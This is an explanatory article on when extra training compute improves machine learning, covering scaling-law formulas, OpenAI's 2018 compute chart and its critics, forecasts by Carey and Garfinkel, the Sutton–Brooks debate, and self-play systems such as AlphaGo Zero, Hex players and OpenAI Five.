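# When more compute improves machine learning, and when it does not

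## The claim that compute helps only where more of it still pays

In machine learning, programs get better at a task by adjusting themselves to data. The field's best-known results since 2012 have used more and more computing power, and some researchers conclude that the field advances mainly by using more of it. Others reply that the famous results came from problems people chose because extra computing power was still improving results there, so they are poor evidence about other problems. The dispute dates to 2018, when the AI company OpenAI published a chart of the largest training runs, and it affects any forecast of progress based on future computing budgets.

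### Compute and how to count it

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a program feeds it examples and calculates the loss, a score of how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The program then works out which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves each one slightly in that direction, and repeats the cycle, often millions of times.

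Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Because the totals are so large, researchers also count in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for one day, about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. For language models, a common estimate, which *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) also uses, is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training run. By this estimate, training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

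That is training compute, which goes into fitting the parameters before anyone uses the model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer each question. A developer can raise it too, by running the model longer or many times on the same question.

### The return curve

A return curve plots performance against compute for one method on one task. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) puts only the run with the lowest loss at each amount of compute on the curve, whatever its model size, amount of data or training settings. A run with bad settings can have a higher loss than the best run with the same compute, so one disappointing large run is weak evidence that compute has stopped helping.

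Over wide ranges many of these curves fit a simple formula:

E = F + a·C^(−b)

E is the error, C is the compute, and F is the floor, the error that no amount of compute removes for a given task, dataset and method. Researchers estimate the positive constants a and b from the runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a scaling law with the same expression, using different letters. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted it to models of images, video and mathematics problems in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They call F the irreducible loss and a·C^(−b) the reducible loss.

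The exponent b determines how much more compute is needed to reduce the error by a given proportion. If compute grows by a factor k, the reducible error is multiplied by k^(−b). Halving it requires k^b = 2, so k = 2^(1/b).

| Exponent b | Reducible error left after doubling compute | Left after ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 93% | 79% | 1,024 times |
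| 0.05 | 97% | 89% | 1,048,576 times |

The top row resembles classical statistics. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that in models with finitely many dimensions, error typically falls in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −1/2 or −1 (his variable is data, not compute). The exponents for large neural networks have been much closer to zero. Henighan and colleagues found b = 0.1 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and fits for language models have given values near 0.05.

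Gains shrink even where the formula holds exactly. On ordinary axes the slope of the curve is −a·b·C^(−(b+1)), from which Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, conclude that marginal gains decline with scale. This is easy to miss on logarithmic axes, where log(E − F) = log a − b·log C is a straight line. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that the straight lines AI companies publish as good news also show severe diminishing returns. The essay grants that the spending may still make sense, since the money a system earns could grow much faster than its technical scores. The claim here concerns the marginal return to compute, not revenue. That return is the improvement that the next unit or the next doubling of compute brings with the method held fixed, and compute "pays" when that improvement is worth noticing.

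The floor can matter more than b. Suppose a classifier gets 10 percent of its cases wrong and b is 0.5, the most favorable value in the table. If the floor is 1 percent, then 9 points are reducible, and four times the compute brings the error down to 5.5 percent. If the floor is 9.8 percent, the same increase brings the error down only to 9.9 percent, and no amount of compute would bring it below 9.8 percent. A higher b would only make the reducible 0.2 points shrink faster.

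Something close to this happened with very small images. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues fitted a loss floor of 3.13 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information) and an exponent of 0.19. Their formula gives a loss of about 3.16 with one petaflop/s-day of compute and about 3.14 with a hundred. They describe billion-parameter models as nearly perfect models of these images.

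Researchers usually infer floors from the bend of a curve, though, and seldom observe them. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) divides a learning curve into an opening region where the model has too few examples to learn much, a middle region where the power law holds, and a last region of irreducible error, for which mislabelled examples are one likely cause. Its experiments reached the last region only on toy problems. Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful floor for natural text even with the largest language models of the time. Zhao and Ren add that a fitted exponent describes one family of models over the measured range, and that forecasts become less certain the further they extend beyond it.

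A floor applies to a particular measure, so anyone who claims a problem is exhausted should say by which measure. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image generators further to name the object in a photograph, accuracy kept improving with model size even after the generators' own loss had come close to its floor. The small remaining reducible loss apparently contained information that mattered for recognising objects.

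### Three readings of the claim

The claim that "compute helps only where more of it still pays" is a tautology if "pays" refers to a marginal return above zero. It then means only that compute helps where it helps, so no experiment could contradict it.

The claim can also mean that researchers picked the problems behind the famous compute-heavy results because more compute was helping there. There is some reason to suspect this. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces the caption of OpenAI's chart, which describes the entries as relatively well known, compute-heavy for their time, and documented in enough detail for an estimate. A compute-heavy project that failed would rarely become well known. The history in *AI and Compute*, a policy report on how much longer computing power can drive AI progress, also fits this suspicion. The largest early models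 classified images, where researchers soon learned that more compute reliably gave better results. Once such systems began to beat people on some image tasks, researchers moved on to other priorities, including games.

Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher at Fast.ai, offered an explanation of the chart that doesn't depend on selection. He said technical people use whatever big machines they can get, so the chart recorded only growing supply. Whether or not he is right, the selection claim can be tested. Someone could list problems by a rule that ignores compute, measure how much more compute improves results on each, and compare those gains with the gains in the celebrated cases. Similar gains would refute the claim. A cruder check would be to search for runs that used a lot of compute and failed without getting much attention.

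The predictive claim is more ambitious. It holds that features of a problem can be used to predict whether more compute will help. An early version appears in *On AI and Compute*, a forum essay written in response to OpenAI's analysis. The essay argues that chess and Go are probably the ideal case for learning by trial and error because a program can play itself rapidly, and that it is unclear how the approach would transfer to situations without self-play. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) made numerical forecasts. It took existing learning curves from several domains, set a target error for each with the help of experts, and calculated how much data would be needed to reach it. Language needed the most data because its error fell most slowly as data grew. These forecasts extended known curves, whereas the strong form of the predictive claim would require forecasting from the nature of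 the problem, before anyone had done the expensive training.

Zhao and Ren show what a mathematical version might look like. Under their assumptions, a network must divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and fit the target within each. If the inputs vary along d independent dimensions and the target has smoothness s (roughly, how gently it changes), halving the bound on the error takes 2^(d/s) times as many cells. With s = 1, that factor is 1,024 for ten dimensions and about a million for twenty. Because the result relates an upper bound on error to the number of cells, not directly to compute, it explains how a problem's structure could determine its exponent but doesn't show that it does so in practice.

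One can test the predictive claim by writing down a forecast for a problem before running the method with ten or a hundred times the compute. The claim becomes less credible if results don't improve on a problem with every favourable feature, or if they keep improving on an unfavourable one.

One of the first reactions to the chart already stated the claim conditionally. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, a 2018 news article, collected comments from researchers and journalists, including Stephen Merity, previously a senior research scientist at Salesforce. He wrote that if some underlying technique can use vast compute effectively "for a given real task", then "the amount of compute available for this purpose is astronomical." His examples of such techniques were architecture search, in which a program designs the network, and self-play. His claim applies only to tasks for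 which such a technique exists. In *The compute and data moats are dead*, written as Smerity, he argued that excess compute often ends up as a crutch and that the amount a task seems to need tends to fall fast. One of his examples is the network that learned to recognise cats on 16,000 processor cores in 2012 and needed three servers a year later.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions help test whether Merity's condition holds for a given task. They are a rule of thumb with reasons behind it, not an established theory. As late as 2021, Hutter wrote that theoretical understanding of scaling was largely lacking outside the simplest models.

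Can compute supply more training signal, or make use of more? By training signal is meant whatever tells the model how to improve: labelled pictures, text to predict, the result of a game. The reason for asking is visible in a longer version of the formula, which *From Approximation to Emergence* gives as

E = F + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Suppose D cannot grow. A larger model then shrinks only the middle term, and the error stays above F + B·D^(−β) however much the developer spends on size. Scarce data act as a second floor on top of the first. A simulator, a program that stands in for the task's environment, removes this obstacle where it is accurate enough, because running it longer produces new experience and D rises along with C.

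Training and search both depend on telling good outputs from bad ones as fast as the computer produces them, so a machine has to score the results. An automatic check that does this is called a verifier. Proof checkers serve this purpose in formal mathematics, unit tests in software, and the rules in a board game. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of independent attempts. Five hundred attempts then have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one correct solution, but someone or something still has to identify it. If a person must read all five hundred, the person's time becomes the limit, and more compute only adds attempts to read. Zhao and Ren therefore distinguish the chance that at least one candidate is correct from the accuracy of the answer finally delivered.

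Headroom is the distance between the present score and the best score the task allows. If 1 percent of the labels in an image test are wrong, a system that scores 98 percent can gain only about one more point, however much compute it uses. Headroom differs from the distance to the floor, F, because F depends on the method and the dataset as well as the task. A better method or cleaner training data can lower F but can't raise the best score that a flawed test allows.

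The last question is whether the method's gains flatten, meaning that the error falls more slowly than the earlier straight line on logarithmic axes would predict. Shrinking gains alone don't count, since every power law has them. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that flattening must happen near the floor and that the straight line is only an approximation valid far above it. Gains can also flatten for reasons that have little to do with the task. In Zhao and Ren's plot of test losses for Pythia, a public family of language models, the small models level off as training tokens accumulate while the run with 12 billion parameters keeps improving, so a plateau at one size does not prove that the method has plateaued.

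Researchers disagree about whether a new method can change the slope of the scaling curve or only shift the curve. Forethought holds that algorithmic progress has lowered the constant in front of the scaling law and left the scaling behaviour as poor as before. In Zhao and Ren's mathematical model, a method can also change the slope. The position of six atoms takes 18 coordinates, but moving or turning the whole molecule doesn't change its chemistry, so a network with that fact built in works in 12 dimensions instead of 18. In the model, this raises the exponent by 50%. The result is a derivation, not an experiment, but it gives a reason to ask about flattening separately for each method.

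Of the four questions, the one about flattening is closest to the tautology, because its answer comes from the return curve itself. That answer counts as a prediction only when someone works it out from small runs and then tests it on larger ones.

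## The 2018 chart of the largest training runs

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, a short post about a chart that plotted well-known machine learning systems by date and training compute. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was near the start. The largest entry was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself. Compute rose about 300,000-fold between the two, and OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months (early commentary used 3.5).

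These two numbers are consistent, because a 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, and 18.2 doublings in the 61 months between the two systems is one every 3.4 months. In a later addendum, OpenAI estimated that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. At that pace, compute would have risen sixfold in the same 61 months.

### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI counted the operations used to train each model because it thought this number was more likely than chip speed or data centre size to track how powerful the best systems were. It used two methods to count them, and AlexNet illustrates both.

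The direct method starts from the design of the network. Processing one image takes AlexNet about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication followed by an addition, so each step counts as two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the total is three times the forward cost. The training set had 1.2 million images, and the program went through it 90 times:

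1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI prints 0.0054, probably because it rounded the inputs it shows.

The other method needs only the hardware and the training time. AlexNet's developers reported five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips seldom run at their peak, so OpenAI assumed a third of it:

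2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

With OpenAI's rounding this becomes 0.0058. The two methods rely on different information, so their agreement is reassuring.

OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, though some entries required rougher guesses. Its figure for Google's translation system, 79 petaflop/s-days, includes a multiplier of about 32 because the production model used far more data than the version whose hardware Google had described. Without the multiplier, the figure would be about 2.5 petaflop/s-days.

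Such errors hardly affect the growth rate. If OpenAI was wrong by a factor of three at both ends of the chart, in opposite directions, the true rise would be either 33,000-fold, with a doubling time of 4.1 months, or 2.7-million-fold, with a doubling time of 2.9 months. The choice of which systems to include matters more.

### Which systems reached the top

For its chart, OpenAI chose results that used a lot of compute for their time. Its appendix lists recent important results that used less. The table compares some of the chart's largest entries with the results in that appendix. The AlphaGo Zero figure comes from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), and the others are OpenAI's.

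| Result | Task or purpose | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| **Chart** | | |
| AlphaGo Zero | Playing Go | 1,860 |
| Google's neural machine translation | Translation | 79 |
| Neural architecture search | Designing image classifiers | 22 or 31, depending on the method |
| Xception | Classifying images | 5.0 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Recognising speech | 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the method |
| **Appendix of results with modest compute** | | |
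| Transformer | Translation | 0.089 |
| Learning to align and translate | Translation | 0.018 |
| Generative adversarial networks | Generating images | under 0.006 |
| Adam | Adjusting parameters during training | under 0.0007 |
| Word2Vec | Representing words as lists of numbers | under 0.00045 |
| Variational autoencoders | Generating data such as images | under 0.0000055 |

AlphaGo Zero used about 24 times as much compute as the translation system. The chart's logarithmic axis makes this gap look modest. A commenter on *Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth*, a December 2018 forum essay, pointed out that on a linear axis the AlphaGo work dwarfs everything else.

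The problems at the top of the chart were favourable cases for training signal and scoring. In Go, the rules decide who won, and a program can play as many games as the available compute allows. Architecture search tests each candidate network automatically. Translation, image classification and speech recognition came with large collections of examples that people had already produced. OpenAI's calculations include no robots that learn by handling real objects and no problems from biology, so the chart as a whole leans heavily towards such favourable cases.

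OpenAI's own history of the period roughly matches Merity's condition that vast compute becomes useful where somebody has a technique that can use it. OpenAI wrote that large results between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, and that bigger runs had limited value because splitting the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns. Methods that could make good use of more chips, including architecture search and the self-play training behind AlphaGo Zero, then raised the limit "at least for some applications." OpenAI also conceded that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of existing algorithms.

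The appendix includes the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. It used about 1/21,000 of the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which followed four months later, and roughly 1/900 of OpenAI's estimate for the translation system. OpenAI warned that its figures for these lower-compute results were less certain, and it gave no rule for choosing the results, so the appendix can't show how often important work needs little compute. The Transformer does show that a very important result can need little compute, and OpenAI never denied this.

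The Transformer is only partly evidence against the importance of compute, because a discovery that took little compute can make later compute more productive. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a Transformer, and it used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Most of the appendix lists methods that other people could build on, whereas the top of the chart is mainly record performances.

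Learning to play games does not always take much compute. OpenAI estimates that training DQN, DeepMind's program for Atari video games, took 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 of the compute used for AlexNet.

### A larger sample

OpenAI fitted its trend to 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted trends to different parts of the collection.

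| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All 31 | 3.7 months |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 24, without the exceptionally large ones | 4.5 months |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | All 93 | 5.7 months |
| 2016 to 2022, record-setters only | 7, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 8.5 months |
| 2016 to 2022, record-setters only | 9, without those two | 7.5 months |

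Over the years OpenAI's chart covers, the larger sample gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Leaving out the seven exceptionally large systems, which include the AlphaGo family, lengthens it to 4.5 months. Those systems made the chart steeper, but compute was growing very fast without them. Adding the years after 2017 changes the trend more than leaving them out does.

The last two rows cover only systems that set a new record for compute. Here, removing AlphaGo Master (an earlier 2017 version) and AlphaGo Zero makes the growth faster instead of slower. Both came early in the 2016–2022 period and were so large that they raised the left end of the fitted line. They also kept later, smaller systems from counting as records, so the sample grows from seven to nine without them. The line then fits better, accounting for 93 percent of the variation instead of 66 percent.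 (The paper's text gives the doubling time with the two programs as a year, but its table gives 8.5 months.) On OpenAI's chart, the same programs were at the right end and made the line steeper. The trend is a poor guide to the next few years because it depends so much on where these two projects fall.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer to see two trends in the data. The compute used to train ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months, while from late 2015 a few large companies ran much bigger projects, whose compute doubled every nine or ten months. On this account, OpenAI mixed the two groups and mistook the jump between them for growth. The researchers admit that they first picked out the large systems by eye and chose a numerical threshold afterwards, and they are not confident in the distinction.

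Their sample doesn't remove the selection effect. To be included, a system generally had to advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. A project that used a lot of compute but achieved nothing would have met neither criterion. The study is therefore a good check on OpenAI's growth rate but a weak test of whether compute produced the successes. The trend was least regular for games. Compute doubled about every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems, but the estimate for games was too uncertain to rule out a decline.

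### What the growth rate was supposed to mean

OpenAI's account partly supports Jeremy Howard's view that the chart records only the supply of compute. The company attributed the growth mainly to researchers who ran more chips in parallel and to organisations willing to pay for them. But supply can't explain everything, because DeepMind used far more compute to train AlphaGo Zero than Google used to train the Transformer in the same year, although both belonged to Alphabet.

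*Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth* offers some indirect support for Howard. If computing power were the bottleneck, researchers would work hard to save it. Instead, many chose their training settings by grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list, although more efficient methods existed. They also neglected known ways to speed up training, like those Howard's team had used. The habits the essay describes also fit a commenter's explanation that researchers who expect progress from new ideas will test them on small problems, where compute is plentiful, while large unsolved problems may still be short of it.

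Carey asked how long anyone could pay for the trend. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in a little under a year. The price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and the most a private company could spend on one experiment at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Spending could therefore rise 2,000-fold, enough to sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend $200 billion, one percent of American GDP, could sustain it for five or six years, and chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more. This gave him a range of 3.5 to 10 years.

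In his footnotes, he mistakes 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise, for the number of tenfold rises per year. With that corrected, the trend reaches the private limit after about 3.5 to 4.2 years, so his conclusion stands. He stressed that these were upper bounds and that the trend could end sooner. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last five more years on existing hardware technology.

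In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post he revised in February 2019, Garfinkel used the same growth rate to argue for pessimism. If AI systems had needed far more compute than people realised to achieve their known results, then each unit of compute had achieved less than people thought. Suppose an observer credits a hundredfold rise in compute over five years with ten units of progress, or five units per tenfold increase. If the rise was in fact 300,000-fold, or about five and a half tenfold increases, the estimate falls to 1.8 units per tenfold increase. And if growth that fast can't last, progress should soon slow down.

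Garfinkel thought this should be the default reading because people apply it elsewhere. When drug companies spend ever more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate, nobody takes the spending as a sign of imminent breakthroughs. He assumed that compute was one of the main drivers of progress and that little else changed. He also allowed that an optimist could argue from a threshold, by estimating how much compute a system needs to match the human brain, showing that it will become available before growth stops, and showing that having it would nearly be enough. He found it very hard to make all three steps convincing.

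The forum essay *On AI and Compute*, from March 2019, tried to loosen the argument with a rough equation:

Capability = Compute × Algorithms

If systems used more compute than people thought, then either their algorithms are worse or the systems are more capable than people thought. Garfinkel concluded that the algorithms are worse because he took capability as already known. The essay's author replied that nobody can measure overall capability precisely, so part of the correction could be a higher estimate of capability, but conceded that the default should be to lower the estimate of the algorithms.

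How much room this leaves depends on the meaning of capability. A program's score on an image test or its record at Go doesn't change when someone discovers how much compute it used. Its distance from human ability in general is far less certain, and the essay's author may be right about that. When a commenter asked what would follow if a good measure of that distance existed, the author agreed that Garfinkel would be right if researchers had already known, before OpenAI's post, roughly how capable AI was and how fast it was advancing.

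The essay also relied on the threshold argument, using estimates of the brain's computing power that are lower than most of those Carey collected. Carey's range for eighteen years of brain activity is 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, so depending on the estimate, AlphaGo Zero had either already passed the threshold or was far below it.

### Sutton and Brooks

That same month Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), made the best-known argument for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin." Researchers build in what they know about a problem because it helps right away, but the gains later level off, and a simpler approach that can use more compute overtakes theirs.

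His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go two decades later, with self-play added. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute becomes available.

Sutton's examples raise the same doubt about selection as OpenAI's chart. Two are board games with exact rules, and the other two are recognition tasks for which people could assemble large sets of examples. They are good evidence that general methods tend to outperform others eventually on such problems, but not that they will do so where experience is hard to gather or where nobody can score the results. His explanation also differs from OpenAI's. Sutton relied on the falling price of computation, which researchers benefit from just by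 waiting, while the growth on the chart came mostly from larger spending.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered six days later in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that convolutional networks, the standard design for recognising images, have human knowledge built into them, namely that an object remains the same wherever it appears in the picture. He wrote that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this from examples. He also thought the networks needed more built-in knowledge. People perceive the colour of a surface as roughly constant in changing light, and a network without this ability had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign. In his view, teaching such things through huge labelled datasets or a carefully designed network only moved the human work somewhere else.

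Brooks's other objections concerned resources. People can learn from a handful of examples what a network needs enormous datasets to learn, and only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs. Moore's law was slowing down, which weakened Sutton's main premise. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, against 20 watts for a human brain, and special chips that reduced the power would suit only one kind of network. Brooks concluded that researchers should compare all the resources each solution requires, including human ingenuity.

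Sutton and Brooks agree on more of the facts than the titles of their posts suggest. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. He regards these as a small remainder after researchers discarded most of their hand-built knowledge, whereas Brooks regards them as the reason the networks work with a practical amount of compute. Both can be right, since built-in structure may save a lot of compute now and still become a limit later if it excludes correct solutions. One commenter on Brooks's post similarly suggested building in constraints that rule out only wrong answers.

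### The forecasts in hindsight

Carey calculated how large training runs would be when private companies ran out of money for larger ones. He found that after 3.7 years of growth at the 2018 rate, or by the spring of 2022 counting from his post, the largest training run would use about 1.3 × 10^7 petaflop/s-days.

The trend did not continue. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 × 10^6 petaflop/s-days, for Grok 4, which xAI released that July. This was less than half of what the trend implied for three years earlier. If the trend had continued until Grok 4's release, the largest run would have used about 5,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, compute doubled about every eight months on average.

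Brockman's forecast was therefore wrong. Carey's holds only as an upper bound, because growth slowed long before anyone reached his spending limits. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, both far below $20 billion. They also report, from earlier work, that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, despite coming three years later.

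In January 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser that reused OpenAI's title, *AI and Compute*. The report suggested that the slowdown might already have begun because of the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. It also predicted a partial shift towards better algorithms and more specialised methods. Algorithms did improve, but the largest runs kept growing too. Grok 4 used about 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

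Garfinkel was right that the 2018 growth rate could not last. His expectation that progress would soon slow down has done worse. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, was still rising in 2026. A slightly fuller version of the essay's equation helps to show what went wrong:

growth in capability = r × growth in compute + contribution of everything else

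Here r is the return to compute, and "everything else" includes better algorithms and data. Garfinkel argued that faster growth in compute, with capability unchanged, implies a lower r. Conversely, if compute grows more slowly than the trend and capability keeps rising, either r is higher than he inferred or the other contributions are larger. Some of the difference may also come from compute excluded from the chart, such as experiments before the final run and inference compute.

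Garfinkel's correction was probably too large because it took the growth rate of the most expensive projects as the growth rate of the field. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2017, excluding the exceptionally large systems, implies a rise of about 12,000-fold over 61 months, not 300,000-fold. Garfinkel had noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects and might imply little about progress if typical budgets mattered more.

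Still, the period since 2018 does not fully test his argument, because compute kept growing, though more slowly, with a doubling time of eight months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's compute for research and development, excluding inference, with AI time horizons, the length of task that AI systems can complete at a given reliability. Both rose exponentially at nearly the same rate. If compute caused the longer horizons, a real slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable systems, much as Garfinkel expected. But the similar trends are weak evidence that compute was the cause, since algorithms were improving over the same years.

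The capability measures also have a selection effect. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can score easily, and more compute is most likely to help with those tasks. An index built from such tests could keep rising even if extra compute did little to improve performance on work that is hard to score.

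## Games learned by self-play in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing. It chooses actions by a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. Nobody has to supply the right action in advance, but the program needs experience, often a lot of it. A simulator can provide that experience for as long as there is compute to run it. Board games are the simplest case because a short set of rules defines the whole environment.

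### How AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data

AlphaGo Zero, the largest entry on OpenAI's chart, started with random moves and learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training loop built around one neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value that estimates who will win.

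1. The program searches before each move by running 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every position on the way, a simulation takes the move with the highest Q + c·P·√n/(1 + N). Q is the average value found beyond that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is how often the search has tried it, n is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that look promising but have had few tries. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.
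2. The program plays a move that the search tried often, then searches again for the other side, until the game ends. The rules give the result, z, as +1 or −1.
3. Training moves the network's probabilities p towards the search's move frequencies π, and its value v towards the result z. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is (z − v)² − π·log p.
4. The updated network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over the production of games, and the loop continues.

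The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. In the final program, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. The difference between two Elo ratings gives the odds of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. Training transfers some of the search's strength to the network, which then guides a stronger search.

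Almost all the compute goes into making training data. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. If a game takes 150 moves, those games required about 1.2 trillion evaluations by the network. Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions. Even if training on a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it, training uses less than one percent of the total.

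The rules also provide an exact score, although Go required an adjustment. Human scoring is ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so Silver and colleagues trained the program with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a variant that a computer can always apply. Because the program has the rules, its search can also return to any position and try another move.

Carey does not say which of AlphaGo Zero's two runs used the 1,860 petaflop/s-days he reports. In the three-day run, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after about 2.5 million games. Carey calculates that playing that many games would take 285 years at an hour each. The second run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games with a network twice as deep, so it used roughly twelve times as much compute as the first. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master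 by 89 games to 11.

The methods had changed too, so these victories do not isolate the effect of compute. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, two changes made since AlphaGo Lee each added about 600 Elo. They also trained a network of the new design on games by human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-play program did, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

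*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied a generic version of the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. In all three games, both players see the whole board and one side's gain is the other's loss. Silver and colleagues thought their method was most directly suited to games of this kind.

### A return curve that ends at perfect play

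In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how the performance of AlphaZero's method on the game Hex changes with compute. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The rules are simple and work on a board of any size. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones knew exactly how far a trained player was from perfect play.

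He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, had them play one another, and recorded the best rating reached with each amount of compute.

On every board, the rating stayed near the level of random play until compute passed a minimum. It then rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute and levelled off at perfect play. A gain of 500 Elo multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(500/400), or about 18. Doubling compute multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which Jones rounds to winning two games out of three. This trend describes the best results across all the networks, and individual runs could stop improving before they reached perfect play.

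Jones also found that the compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, or almost 120,000-fold from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Curves fitted only to the smaller boards predicted the curves for the larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as he added boards to the fit. This gives the predictive claim some support, since board size is a feature of the problem. The support is limited because all the boards were for the same game, Hex, and predicting the curve for an unfamiliar game would be much harder.

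A player can also use compute during the game, by searching further before each move. On the 9 by 9 board, ten times as much training compute reduced the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. He attributes the trade-off to the fact that search has to improve play only in the current position, while training has to improve it across all positions.

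*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros on Connect Four and Pentago, in which playing strength also followed a power law in compute.

### Dota 2 and a reward that people designed

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters fight in real time on a partly hidden map. One game takes about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game by playing against current and older versions of itself.

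In June 2018 OpenAI was training OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, which produced 180 years of play a day. Berner and colleagues report that the number of GPUs updating the network later peaked at 1,536. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play, an average of 250 years a day. Berner and colleagues estimate the training compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, less than half of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

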